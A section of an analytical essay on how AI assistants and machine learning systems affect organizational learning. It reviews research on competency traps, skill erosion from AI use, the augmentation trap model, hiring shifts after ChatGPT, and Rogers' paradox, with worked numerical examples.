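Case studies can reveal more about what managers were thinking. Kodak is the best-known company that failed to move from film to digital photography. Vinokurova (2023) noted in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* that most accounts blame inertia and describe a firm that underestimated the chance of technological change. Its competitor Polaroid, which dominated instant photography, doesn't fit that description. According to Davies's MIT lecture slides, *Polaroid*, the company set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and was spending more than 40% of its research budget on digital imaging by 1989. It had a prototype digital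 camera in 1992, but according to Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000*, management and other problems delayed the launch until 1996. By 1997, over 90% of revenue still came from established products, and digital imaging had lost at least $120 million.

*Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000), which Davies quotes, is a study of Polaroid. Polaroid's managers believed that a photography company makes its money on film, as a razor company does on blades. This had been true for decades, but digital cameras use no film. Tripsas and Gavetti concluded that managers' beliefs direct which abilities a company looks for and builds. Polaroid had practiced digital technology for years, so lack of practice with it can't have been the whole problem, though the company had much less practice at selling cameras without film.

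One company's failure can show how a trap might work, but not how common such traps are. Other companies may have held equally firm beliefs and prospered, and researchers have less reason to write about them.

### Whether AI use erodes skill

In a competency trap, people become too attached to a skill they have. A different worry about AI assistants is that people will lose skills because the assistant does the work for them.

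Some of the most direct evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Catrinescu (2026) describes in *The Capability Transfer*. Four colonoscopy centers in Poland began routinely using an AI system that detects growths on the video. The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some in the three months before the change and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

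The drop is large, but the study can't establish that the doctors lost skill. It was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed at those centers could have contributed. Once the AI system was in routine use, doctors may also have left it off for particular kinds of patients, who may have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but only for those they had recorded. Doctors used to an on-screen prompt may also have been watching less carefully, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The comparison also leaves out colonoscopies done with AI, so patients as a whole may have been better off.

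How people use an assistant also seems to matter. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites studies of programmers and students in which those who handed over whole tasks lost conceptual understanding, while some other ways of working with AI preserved learning. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in the AI did less critical thinking. But a survey can't show which caused which, and people may reasonably think less about tasks that AI does well.

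*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also gives the best evidence against the worry. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. The paper concludes that nobody yet knows whether generative AI will follow the same pattern.

People may not notice when they are losing a skill, partly because working with AI feels easy. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a large behavioral experiment, found that AI help can make tasks feel shorter because they take less effort. In the spreadsheet example, engineers with this illusion would overestimate how much the assistant helps them now and be even less likely to practice anything else. Developers could worsen the problem by tuning an assistant to please its users. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that users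 often prefer an assistant that saves them effort, and that these immediate preferences may reveal little about whether their abilities are growing or shrinking.

### The augmentation trap

Even someone who knows that AI will erode a worker's skill may choose to use it. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, built a mathematical model of this choice. A worker with skill S uses AI with intensity u, from 0 for not at all to 1 for full automation. Output is

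(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

where the first term is the worker's own contribution and the second is the AI's. The AI contributes α regardless of skill, β measures how much more it contributes in skilled hands, and γ makes additional use less valuable. Skill moves toward 1 − u times the worker's full potential, at a rate κ. A worker who never uses AI therefore reaches full potential, and one who automates everything eventually has no skill left.

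As an example, suppose a worker starts at a full potential of 1, with α = 0.9, β = 1, γ = 0.15 and κ = 0.3 per year. If the person choosing u values output 10% less for each year they must wait for it, the best choice is u = 0.5. Output jumps from 1 to 1.41 on adoption, then declines as skill erodes, dropping below 1 after nearly six years and settling at about 0.91. For the person who chose u, the early gains still outweigh the later losses, making the whole stream of output about 4% more valuable than it would be without AI.

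For a worker who discounts the future by only 5% a year, the same policy is worth about 1.6% less than never using AI, and the best choice of u would have been about 0.14. Caosun and Aral define the augmentation trap as a case in which someone else chooses a level of AI use that leaves the worker worse off over a lifetime than using no AI. A manager who expects to leave in three years gets most of the benefit, while the worker is left with eroded skill for the rest of their career.

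In the model, a worker who chooses freely and values skill only for the output it produces never falls into the trap. But that worker also has perfect foresight, which someone who misjudges how much time AI saves lacks.

Caosun and Aral sort jobs into five groups, with an example of each.

| Best use of AI | Result in the long run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | Plumbing |
| Partial | Worse than without AI | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts |
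| Full automation | Worse than without AI | Customer service scripts |
| Partial | Better than without AI | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| Full automation | Better than without AI | Data entry |

They count experienced doctors who use diagnostic AI among those who gain in the long run. This is consistent with the Polish study, because in the model a doctor's unaided skill can fall while the doctor and the AI together do better than the doctor did alone.

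When β is below 1, AI helps unskilled workers more than skilled ones, and the model can produce two kinds of career. Workers who start below some level of skill use AI heavily, lose skill, and so use it even more, until they have no skill left. Those who start above that level use AI sparingly and reach their full potential. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, the dividing line is at a third of full potential. A manager with a shorter time horizon raises that line, so a worker who started just above it may lose all skill instead of becoming an expert.

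The parameters are illustrative, so the model shows that such losses are possible but not how often they occur. It also holds the quality of the AI fixed. AI has been improving quickly, which means a rising α in the model, and a high enough α makes even full automation better than working without AI.

### Skills that firms have stopped hiring for

An organization can also lose a skill by no longer hiring people who have it. In *Skill Deprioritization*, Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) analyzed job postings from 1,820 publicly listed US companies around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared companies whose occupations were more exposed to generative AI with less exposed companies. After the release, more exposed companies reduced their demand for coordination skills by 21.3% and for skills in dividing up tasks by 23%. Demand also fell for skills in monitoring and in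 handling operational exceptions, meaning problems and unplanned events. It did not change significantly for skills in assigning tasks to people, designing incentives or resolving conflicts.

Organizations discover their errors partly through monitoring and exception handling. A company that hires fewer people for this work relies on AI, or on its remaining staff, to detect problems.

But job postings show what employers want from new hires, not what their current staff can do. Devigili and colleagues interpret the results as early signals of what companies expected AI to change, not as proof that the companies had reorganized. They also had to assume that more and less exposed companies would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT, even though rising interest rates were leading many technology companies to cut hiring at the time. Those cuts can't easily explain why demand fell for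 some organizing skills and not others, but they may have contributed to the size of the drop.

Fewer openings for beginners could have a larger effect, because experts start out as beginners. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, according to payroll research that Catrinescu cites. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of young people's recent difficulties to other causes, including a cooling economy. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts get so much out of AI because they spent years learning to tell when a confident answer is wrong, and that AI now lets newcomers skip those years.

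Catrinescu extended Caosun and Aral's model from one worker to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors can become seniors only by practicing on tasks that AI doesn't cover, and AI covers more tasks every year. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035, but its capacity for work that AI can't do falls by at least 41% over the same period. These forecasts depend on how fast AI takes over work that requires experience, which Catrinescu had to assume. The long delay before output falls is more believable than the dates, since a firm can rely on its existing experts for years.

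### When losing a skill becomes a trap

An organization can lose a skill without falling into a competency trap. If an assistant does a job better than people do and will continue to, an organization that lets the skill fade has moved to a better method. People who refuse to use the assistant because they are good at the old method may be in a competency trap.

Skill loss can create a trap, however, if conditions change. Suppose a job is worth 9 with an assistant and 8 without it, where the value of unaided work is the method's potential, 10, multiplied by the engineers' skill, 0.8. The engineers therefore use the assistant, and their unaided skill declines by a tenth with each job they give it. After five jobs, unaided work is worth only 4.7. Now the company moves to a new kind of chemical plant, where the assistant's work is worth 6. The engineers would have done better without it if they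 had kept their skill, but anyone who compares today's payoffs will stay with the assistant. The engineers would have to do three jobs by hand, each with a worse result than the assistant's, before unaided work became the better choice again.

They would also have to notice that the assistant had become worse. For error correction, this may be the most important difference between losing a skill and being slow to learn one. People often use the same knowledge to do a job and to check it, so an engineer who can no longer size a valve may not recognize one that is too small.

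The effect on a panel of reviewers can be hard to see. In the earlier example, with a shared assistant that misses 5% of flaws, each of the five engineers misses 12.5% and the five together miss 0.39%. If the engineers' own judgment then weakens, so that each would miss 30% of flaws alone, each misses 17.5% with the assistant. That is still less than the 20% each missed before they had an assistant, so a manager might see only an improvement. But the panel now misses 0.59% of flaws, about 50% more than before the engineers' judgment weakened.

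Dropping a skill makes most sense when people can check the result without it and can relearn it before they need it. Sending a standard letter meets both conditions, since anyone can read the letter and check it, while dealing with a rare emergency in a chemical plant meets neither. Calculators are a favorable case because they are almost always right, and someone who can estimate will notice a badly wrong answer. Those students were also still learning mathematics, so the studies don't show what would happen to people who stopped learning it.

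Levinthal and March explained why the choice is difficult for organizations. It is often too late to acquire knowledge once an organization needs it, but the organization can't say exactly what it will need before then. Knowledge with an immediate use is easy to justify, but paying to maintain an engineer's ability to size a valve by hand would look like a waste of money in every year the assistant was right.

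Employers can influence whether their staff lose or gain judgment when using AI. In a theory summarized by the University of Bath, Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues expect managers to lose practical judgment when they are under heavy time pressure and use generative AI as a shortcut. They expect judgment to grow when managers must justify their decisions to others, because an AI's explanations often have gaps that managers must fill. The theory still needs testing, but it suggests a problem with the five signatures on the chemical company's safety document. An engineer who only has to sign can rely on the assistant, but would have to work out where the 40°C limit came from before explaining it to the plant manager.

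## Simulations that add a machine learner to the organization

March's simulated organization can learn only from members who disagree with it, and it stops learning once they all agree. A machine learning system, which finds patterns in data, could supply disagreement that the members no longer have. In *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (2021), Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues simulated organizations in which people and such systems learn together. They found that well-prepared systems reduce an organization's need for members who explore. Other researchers instead expect machine learning to make organizations explore less. The two sides differ mainly in their assumptions about the systems' data and whether people keep making decisions.

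### What the simulation adds

As in March's simulation, members learn from the organizational code, and the code learns from knowledgeable members. The machine learning systems also contribute beliefs that they form from data. Suppose the chemical company trains a system on temperature readings from its tanks. The system might predict that a tank will get warmer than 40°C even if the design manual and all five engineers say it won't.

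Sturm and colleagues varied how well the systems learn when people first set them up (initial learning capability) and how much people later adjust the systems to match their own understanding of the problem. In this simulation, members either explore, by adopting the code's beliefs slowly, or exploit, by adopting them quickly. Some of the simulated worlds change over time. *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) sets out the conditions under which each result holds.

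### A substitute for slow learners

Systems with a high initial learning capability reduced the need for human exploration. An extension of Jo's one-question formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the code is wrong, one member is right, and q, the chance per period that the code adopts that member's belief, is 0.5. Suppose also that a system has some chance of finding the right answer in its data. If it finds the answer, it never changes it to match the code, so the code eventually adopts it. If it doesn't, the code can learn the right answer only from the member, as before.

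| Chance that the system finds the truth | Truth wins if the member learns slowly (p = 0.1) | Truth wins if the member learns fast (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 91% | 53% |
| 20% | 93% | 62% |
| 80% | 98% | 91% |

A slow learner is worth 38 percentage points more than a fast one when there is no system, but only about 8 points more when there is a good one. The calculation favors the system because it assumes that the code recognizes a right answer and never copies a wrong one.

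A good system would do some of the unrewarded work of slow learners, and Sturm concludes that people could then learn at whatever pace they prefer. Organizations might also move some of their research budget into setting up the systems. A poorly prepared system doesn't give people this freedom. It depends on human exploration for diversity, according to Lambton College's summary of the article, *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning*.

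### When people adjust the systems

Adjustment mostly helped, but how much it helped depended on the system and on the people adjusting it.

| Initial learning capability | Members exploit | Members explore |
|---|---|---|
| Low | More adjustment helps, but by less and less | More adjustment helps, by more and more |
| High | More adjustment helps by less and less | Adjustment helps up to a point, then does harm |

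An example with made-up numbers shows how adjustment can improve a good system and then make it worse. Suppose a system is right on 24 of 30 questions and is equally accurate on every kind. The engineers know ten of the questions well and get nine of them right, but they get only 12 of the other 20 right. If they replace the system's answers on the ten questions they know, it will be right on 25. If they replace all its answers, it will be right on 21. The same changes would improve a weak system that started with 12 right answers to 17 and then to 21.

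After complete replacement, both systems contain only what the engineers already believed, so neither can correct the engineers. Members who explore keep both their mistakes and their insights longer, which may be why heavy adjustment did harm when these members adjusted a good system.

Sturm and colleagues concluded that an organization must adjust the system at least moderately to reach a high level of knowledge, and that its IT department can't do this alone. Someone who knows the subject has to recognize the system's wrong answers, and that is harder for engineers whose own skill has faded.

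### When the world changes

In a changing world, organizations with machine learning systems still needed members who explored and a code that quickly adopted the beliefs of knowledgeable members. The same combination of slow-learning members and a fast-learning code did best in March's stable world. The more the world changed, the more a system with a high initial learning capability helped. Sturm and colleagues suggest that such systems could reduce the need for drastic measures such as forced staff turnover.

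The benefit requires a large investment in the initial setup and good coordination between people and systems. The systems also need current information. Without retraining or adjustment, they will go out of date, as March's code did once everyone agreed.

This makes it risky to cut back on human exploration while conditions are stable. A company with a good system may do well for years with staff who quickly adopt the official view. If its market or technology then changes, it may need people who think differently and be unable to find them quickly.

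### A trading desk that learned from its system

In *The Case of Human-Machine Trading as Bilateral Organizational Learning*, Sturm, Koppe and colleagues (2021) studied people and a machine learning system learning from each other at a real firm. The firm's traders carry out orders by choosing among more than 190 trading algorithms supplied by brokers. The system chose among only 22 algorithms, which the traders had preselected, and received only four measures of market conditions. It learned from the results of 5,493 of its own trades and about a thousand of the traders' trades.

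For 56 business days the system traded without advising anyone. For the next 40 it also showed traders its predictions of how well each algorithm would do on their current order. The traders' choices matched what the system would advise in 5.3% of trades before they could see the advice and in 34.0% afterwards. This is homogenization of decisions, though the study did not test whether the traders' beliefs also converged.

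The desk's overall performance improved. Sturm's reported statistics imply that a randomly chosen trade from the later period beat one from the earlier period about 52.5% of the time. This gain is small, but it matters because the system alone traded about €10.2 billion a month. Trades also did better when people followed the advice. Part of this difference may be because traders followed the advice more in easier markets, although trades that followed it tended to do better at each level of difficulty.

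Traders influenced the system too. They tried a wider range of algorithms than the system did, and when the researchers retrained it on their trades, it changed some of its advice, including the algorithm it recommended most in common situations. On average, the system was no better than the traders it advised, so the improvement seems to have come from the traders and the system exchanging different experience.

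The study covers one firm before and after a change, so market conditions could explain some of the improvement. One of the researchers also worked there as a trader and helped introduce the system. Eight weeks of advice is too short to show whether the traders would eventually have stopped trying unusual algorithms, leaving the system with less to learn from. Sturm recognizes this danger, noting that people and systems benefit from sharing different approaches but gradually become more alike as they do.

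### Why replacing decisions may narrow learning

*Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu, 2022) argues that an organization that replaces people's decisions with a machine learning model's may end up with fewer different routines, or regular ways of working, and know less about why any of them work. People who do a job themselves develop different routines and come to understand why those routines succeed, whereas a model decides from statistical patterns. Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu expect the replacement to worsen the myopia of learning that Levinthal and March described, although some circumstances could weaken or strengthen the effect.

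Balasubramanian's *AI and Machine Learning* gives the example of a company choosing the five best of 100 job applicants. A model trained on past decisions can make the choice in seconds, but may reject an excellent candidate who doesn't fit its pattern. Five recruiters would have made mistakes too, but probably different ones. The company also won't see how the rejected candidate would have performed, so its later data may never reveal the model's mistake.

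Balasubramanian and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and the 2021 simulation does not refute it, because the simulation makes a different assumption about people. Sturm and colleagues add systems to a group of people who keep learning, whereas Balasubramanian and colleagues consider what happens when systems take over decisions from which people would have learned. The two articles still give similar advice. Sturm and colleagues concluded that people should never be removed completely from the process, even when a task is largely automated.

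The source of the data matters just as much. Tank temperature readings could contradict the design manual, whereas records of the company's past design decisions mostly show what the manual told people to do. A system trained on those records might agree with the company's engineers 95% of the time and still never be right when they are wrong. In the extended version of Jo's formula, its chance of finding the truth would then be zero, and the organization would need its slow learners as much as it did without the system.

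The articles also consider different outcomes. The simulation measures how much the organization knows, while Balasubramanian and colleagues focus on the variety of its routines and its understanding of them. An organization can gain knowledge while losing variety, as the one in March's model does when its members learn fast, so both articles could be right about the same company for a time.

There is some evidence from real companies. *Balance by Machine Redirection?*, by Lee, Sturm and Lee, followed 2,916 organizations and found that investment in machine learning went along with a better balance between exploratory and exploitative innovations. Organizations moved toward whichever kind of innovation they had done less of. The shift toward exploration was strongest in organizations able to use unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without being given right answers.

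These results count against the prediction that machine learning generally makes organizations more short-sighted. But they don't show that the investment caused the change, since companies that want to change direction may be more willing to invest in new technology. Innovations are also a poor measure of variety in everyday work, because a company could launch more unusual products while all its recruiters use one model to choose staff.

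### Who learns and who acts

*Organizational Learning and Enactment in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues, 2024) simulates organizations that learn about their environment and also shape it to fit their beliefs (enactment). It finds that the best way to divide learning and enactment between people and AI depends largely on how the people learn, and that both should be allowed to enact.

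Enactment can hide mistakes. Suppose a hiring system has learned that good engineers come from three universities. If the company hires only from those three, all its good engineers will have gone to them, and its records will seem to support the system. Hendriks's *The Impact of Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration on Learning in Teams, Organizations* describes how a system that selects candidates can gradually change an organization's view of what a good candidate is. If people also make some of the hiring decisions, the company will at least hire a few candidates the system would have turned down and see how they do.

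Hendriks found that organizations may not need to coordinate closely who acts, as long as people and AI work together periodically to keep their beliefs aligned. Alignment removes the disagreement that March advised preserving, but doing it periodically leaves time for people and AI to act on different beliefs and see what happens.

### Who should go first

When people and AI work on a task in sequence, the order can matter. *When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) models a task as a series of yes-or-no decisions, each of which depends on earlier ones. The simulated human gives recent decisions more weight, while the simulated AI weights all the decisions in its memory equally. Whichever goes second starts with some of the first one's decisions.

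For example, suppose a good decision counts as 1 and a bad one as 0, and the next decision will be good if the weighted average of the last five is above 0.5. The second worker inherits three good decisions followed by two bad ones. The AI's average is 0.6, so it keeps making good decisions. If the human gives the five decisions weights of 1 to 5 from oldest to newest, the average is 6/15, or 0.4, so the human makes bad decisions from then on. If the second worker instead inherits three bad decisions followed by two good ones, the AI gets stuck making bad decisions and the human recovers.

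In the full model, the best joint results came when the AI worked after a human who had done well. This challenges the common practice of having AI write a first draft for people to improve. When the human had done badly, an AI that preserved the human's decisions made things worse, and one that ignored them and chose at random did better. Random choice was worse on average, but only it could recover from a bad start. Members' random experiments played a similar role in Rodan's version of March's simulation.

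At the chemical company, an assistant that refined an engineer's valve calculation could therefore preserve the mistaken 40°C assumption through every later step. A calculation made from scratch might be worse in most respects, but it could avoid that mistake.

Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge that real AI systems don't literally weight past decisions equally. Their results may therefore be better evidence about the value of long and short memories than about people and AI. They also ran an AI-assisted experiment on predicting how share prices react to company mergers. It worked better to have an expert choose the variables and a machine then refine the formula than to let the machine search broadly from the start. The broad search found patterns in past deals that did not hold for current ones.

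### An organization's own system and a general assistant

Most of the systems in these studies differ from a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The trading system learned one narrow task from the firm's own results, and the firm's traders decided which algorithms and market measures it could use. A general assistant is already trained when a company starts using it, mostly on material from outside the company, and it answers questions on almost any subject. Employees can give it documents and instructions, but they usually can't retrain it, and it won't learn from a failed valve unless somebody tells it about the failure.

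A general AI assistant could be a better source of disagreement than a system trained only on a company's records, because it may know about events outside the company, such as an accident that happened elsewhere. Balasubramanian notes that the 2022 article did not consider generative AI, which might absorb more human experience than earlier systems could. But the same assistant may give the same advice to every department and to the company's competitors, so they would all be choosing from the same set of options.

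Personal assistants that learn alongside their users are a third possibility. *The Impact of Human-Artificial Intelligence Partnerships on Organizational Learning* (Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) simulates an organization in which people have one-to-one partnerships with such assistants. The organization performed best when people and assistants influenced each other equally. Real partnerships may be less balanced. In a laboratory experiment that Hendriks describes, teams with AI members did better, but people favored their own expertise and often ignored superior solutions from the AI.

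Fifty assistants that each learn from a different person could preserve differences that one shared assistant would remove, but only if each user's experience changed the assistant's advice. Fifty accounts with the same underlying model may differ in tone and in the information they store about their users, yet still give nearly the same answer about a relief valve.

Hendriks also simulated societies with AI designed to reflect regional or national values, and found that even this tailored AI could reduce cultural diversity by blending the beliefs of neighboring groups. AI trained on data biased toward a dominant culture could support diversity at first but later risked polarization by pushing groups with different beliefs toward extreme views. These simulations concern cultures, but a company that gives each department its own assistant could see a similar loss of diversity if neighboring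 departments' records are in the same training data.

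## Two 2026 models of learning from a shared source

In most of the simulations so far, the researcher sets how fast members learn. Real employees choose how much to find out for themselves, and they may choose to find out very little if answers are easy to get. Two models from 2026 cover the effects of easy copying, one on how much group members inquire for themselves and the other on what firms copy and whether they check that it suits them. Neither model includes or tests an AI system, so applying their results to assistants is extrapolation.

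### Why free copying can leave everyone no better off

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described how a population whose members can easily copy what others have learned can end up no better adapted to its surroundings than one in which everyone learns alone. This result is known as Rogers' paradox. In *The Need for Absorptive Capacity Alleviates the Free-Rider Problem in Knowledge Production*, Denrell, Luukkonen and colleagues (2026) derived a version of it for groups such as firms and academic fields.

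Each of n people spends a share q of their time on inquiry and the rest copying what the others have found. One person's payoff is

wq + (1 − q)P

where w is the value of spending all one's time on inquiry and P is the value of spending all of it copying. P depends on how much there is to copy. It equals θ times the sum of the other people's q, where θ measures how much a copier gets from each colleague's inquiry.

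Suppose a team at the chemical company has seven engineers, with θ = 0.4 and w = 0.5. If the other six each spend 10% of their time on inquiry, P is 0.4 × 6 × 0.1 = 0.24. This is less than w, so the seventh engineer does best by only inquiring. If the other six each spend 60%, P is 1.44, which is more than w, so the seventh does best by only copying.

The payoff can also be written as P + q(w − P). If P were greater than w, everyone would stop inquiring, which would leave nothing to copy and reduce P to 0. If P were less than w, everyone would inquire full time, which would raise P to 2.4 and make copying the better choice. All seven can therefore settle only on the share that makes P equal to w, which here is 0.5 / 2.4, or about 21%. The second term is then zero, so each engineer earns w, or 0.5, the same as if copying were impossible.

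The engineers would do much better if all seven spent about 60% of their time on inquiry. Each would then earn 0.88, the most they can get while all making the same choice. This arrangement doesn't last, because an engineer who stopped inquiring would earn 1.45 from the other six's work. Each engineer's inquiry mostly benefits colleagues, so each does too little of it.

### When copying takes knowledge of one's own

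Copying is rarely as easy as this. An engineer who has never sized a relief valve will get little from a colleague's notes on the subject. Absorptive capacity is the prior knowledge a person or firm needs before it can use what others have found. Denrell and colleagues added it by multiplying the value of copying by f(q), which rises with a person's own inquiry:

wq + (1 − q)f(q)P

In the simplest case, f(q) = q, so someone who spends half their time on inquiry can absorb half of what colleagues have found, and someone who spends none can absorb nothing. With the same seven engineers, the share of time they spend on inquiry rises to about 66% and the payoff to 0.68.

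| | Time each spends on inquiry | Payoff | Knowledge available to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Free copying | 21% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Copying with f(q) = q | 66% | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| Free copying, best common share | 60% | 0.88 | 1.18 |

The last column shows the sum of what a person discovers and what they absorb from others. With free copying, each engineer knows considerably less than they would have working alone. Making copying harder fixes this because each engineer then benefits from their own inquiry, which lets them use everyone else's work.

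The payoff rises only to 0.68, mainly because the engineers can't absorb a third of their colleagues' findings. They also inquire slightly more than would be ideal, but this accounts for little of the shortfall. Denrell and colleagues proved that making copying difficult in a different way would avoid this loss. If copying worked perfectly for anyone who had reached the best common share of inquiry, and sufficiently badly for anyone below it, people would choose that share and get the full payoff of 0.88. In the example, halving the value of copying for engineers who spent less than 60% of their time on inquiry would be enough.

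All of this assumes that everyone makes the same choice, which is often untrue. Suppose two of the seven engineers inquire full time and five only copy. The two earn 0.5 and the five earn 0.8, for an average of 0.71, and nobody would gain by switching. Free copying with divided roles does slightly better than the 0.68 that absorptive capacity produced. In such a group, making copying harder can reduce what the copiers earn without leading anyone to inquire more. Denrell and colleagues showed that the copiers' advantage shrinks in large groups if each colleague's contribution to P is small, but many teams are about as small as this one.

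A company can also assign people roles. If a manager told four engineers to inquire and three to copy, the average would be 0.97. This fits Denrell and colleagues' view that managerial control may be crucial when knowledge is simple and easy to write down. They think it may be less necessary when knowledge is complex and tacit, because people who need their own knowledge to learn from others will inquire without being told to.

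The paradox also depends on copying taking time away from inquiry. Denrell and colleagues analyzed another version, based on work by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, in which inquiry takes effort but copying doesn't. In that version, people who copy end up with exactly as much knowledge as they would have had alone, but they are better off because they put in less effort. With θ = 0.4 and seven people, each does 29% as much inquiry as they would have done alone. The paradox returns if copying takes effort too.

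### From colleagues' findings to an assistant's answers

The journal article's abstract applies the model to academia and firms and doesn't mention AI, but its authors connected the model to AI in *Harvard Business Review* the same month. In *Research*, Liu, Denrell and colleagues (2026) argued that AI can stifle innovation by making it too easy to reuse existing knowledge. They proposed "strategic friction", such as requiring evidence of independent effort before someone may use an AI's output. In *Why making AI too easy to use is a risk for business*, Liu gives the example of an analyst who must upload a hypothesis and a list of variables before the assistant will produce a risk assessment.

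These recommendations come from a model of people copying each other. An assistant could plausibly reduce the need for absorptive capacity by explaining a colleague's work to someone who knows nothing about it. In the example, moving from f(q) = q to free copying would lower the payoff from 0.68 to 0.50, even though every engineer would find copying easier. But a reader may understand an explanation and still be unable to tell that it is wrong. The model doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that everything people copy is useful.

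Most of a general assistant's knowledge comes from outside the company, so it also won't run out of answers when the company's engineers stop inquiring. Suppose that time spent copying brings in an extra amount A from an assistant, for a total value of P + A. Denrell and colleagues did not analyze this case, but their method gives the following results for the seven engineers.

| Value of the assistant (A) | Free use: time on inquiry | Free use: payoff | f(q) = q: time on inquiry | f(q) = q: payoff |
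|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 0.50 | 66% | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 8% | 0.50 | 64% | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0.60 | 62% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 60% | 0.89 |

If the assistant is worth less than the engineers' own inquiry, they inquire less and their payoff stays the same. If it is worth more, their payoff rises, but none of them inquires at all. Requiring prior knowledge raises the payoff until A reaches about 0.86 and lowers it beyond that, so the case for friction in this example weakens as assistants improve. The payoffs leave out what happens when the assistant is wrong. A team that does no inquiry has no findings of its own to compare with the assistant's answer about the 40°C limit.

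*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) did include an AI in its simulation, though a very abstract one. It began with Rogers' original setting, in which the world changes and copied knowledge can be out of date. In each round, there was a 1% chance that the best way to behave would change. The 1,000 simulated people could inquire, which worked 63% of the time after accounting for a penalty, or copy another person or the AI without penalty. The AI's knowledge was the average of the population's. In the long run, the population was no better adapted than if everyone had inquired alone.

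Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies. Making the AI unavailable whenever inquiry had better prospects greatly reduced people's reliance on it but did not improve the population's knowledge. Knowledge improved when people could look at the AI's answer, reject it if it was wrong and then inquire for themselves. By the paper's formula, a person with an AI that is right 58% of the time would end up right 84% of the time. This assumes that people recognize every wrong answer, which is hard for someone who asked the AI because they didn't know the answer. Checking also helped less when the world changed very fast.

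When each use of the AI reduced a person's later success at inquiry by a tenth, a population that checked the AI's answers did worse than it had without this skill loss. But if people could also learn from each other, which took more effort than using the AI, they gradually moved away from the AI and kept most of their knowledge. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) reports that in related simulations with three AI systems, matching each learner to a suitable source resolved the paradox.

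### Searching a rugged landscape

The engineers in the previous model differ only in how much they inquire. But two companies that inquire equally can still need different answers. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, Almirall and Tucci (2026) modeled this with a rugged landscape, a standard tool in research on how organizations search for better ways of working.

We can picture a company's options as a map on which each point is one complete way of running the company and the height of the point is how well the company would perform. The company changes one decision at a time, moving one step on the map, and keeps the change if it ends up higher. If the effect of each decision didn't depend on the other decisions, the map would have a single hill, and a company that kept stepping upward would reach the top.

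The effects usually depend on each other. Suppose a manufacturer decides whether to hold small stocks of parts and whether to use nearby suppliers, with these results.

| | Distant suppliers | Nearby suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Large stocks | 6 | 5 |
| Small stocks | 3 | 9 |

A company with large stocks and distant suppliers scores 6. Switching to both small stocks and nearby suppliers would raise its score to 9, but either change alone would lower it, so the company stays where it is. This is called a local peak. Whether holding small stocks is good advice depends on the company's suppliers. Small stocks raise the score by 4 if the suppliers are nearby and lower it by 3 if they are distant.

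Almirall and Tucci's landscapes have 48 such yes-or-no decisions, which allow about 281 trillion combinations. Each decision contributes a random number between 0 and 1 that depends on its own setting and the settings of K other decisions, and a firm's performance is the average of the 48 contributions. A higher K creates more local peaks, and they used five values of K, from 4 to 46. A randomly chosen combination scores 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so small differences in their results can still matter.

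One hundred firms search the same landscape for 400 rounds. In each round, a firm changes a single decision if that improves its performance. It may learn from others only when it is stuck on a local peak, and only within a limited allowance. Almirall and Tucci's main measure, discovery, is the performance of the best combination that any firm has found.

### Copying a leader or choosing from a catalogue

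In one version of the simulation, a stuck firm looks at ten other firms and copies some of the best one's decisions without checking whether they suit it. In another, all firms share a catalogue of practices. The program builds the catalogue by taking the ten best-performing combinations of decisions and listing sets of decisions on which at least two of them agree. A stuck firm works out how up to ten of these practices would perform in its own case and adopts the best one if it is an improvement.

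Almirall and Tucci measured diversity as the share of firms whose combination of decisions was unique. Over the last 200 rounds, this share fell by 0.140, to 0.839, when firms copied the best firm they could see, and by 0.060, to 0.915, when they chose from the catalogue. This is homogenization of decisions, since the simulated firms have no beliefs apart from what they do. By round 400, the firms with the catalogue had also found better combinations, but this advantage was not detectable halfway through, so a short trial could have missed it.

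Firms that learn from a common source can therefore remain much less alike than firms that imitate a leader. Almirall and Tucci attribute this to both the variety in the catalogue and each firm's own judgment of what suits it. The comparison can't separate these causes, because the two versions differ in where the practices come from, how the program bundles them and how firms choose.

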